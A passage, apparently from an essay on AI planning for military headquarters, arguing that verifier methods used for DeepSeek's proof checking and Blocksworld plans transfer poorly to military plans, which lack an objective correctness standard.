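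This is good evidence that developers can improve checking when they work on it directly. A headquarters could copy part of the method by having a separately trained system check plans and by checking the flaws it reports. But DeepSeek's developers could start with experts' grades for proofs, and experts can usually agree on whether a proof is correct. Researchers who measured the gap for Blocksworld could use VAL to determine which plans were valid. A plan to hold a river crossing has no such standard, and the closest substitute is another officer's opinion.
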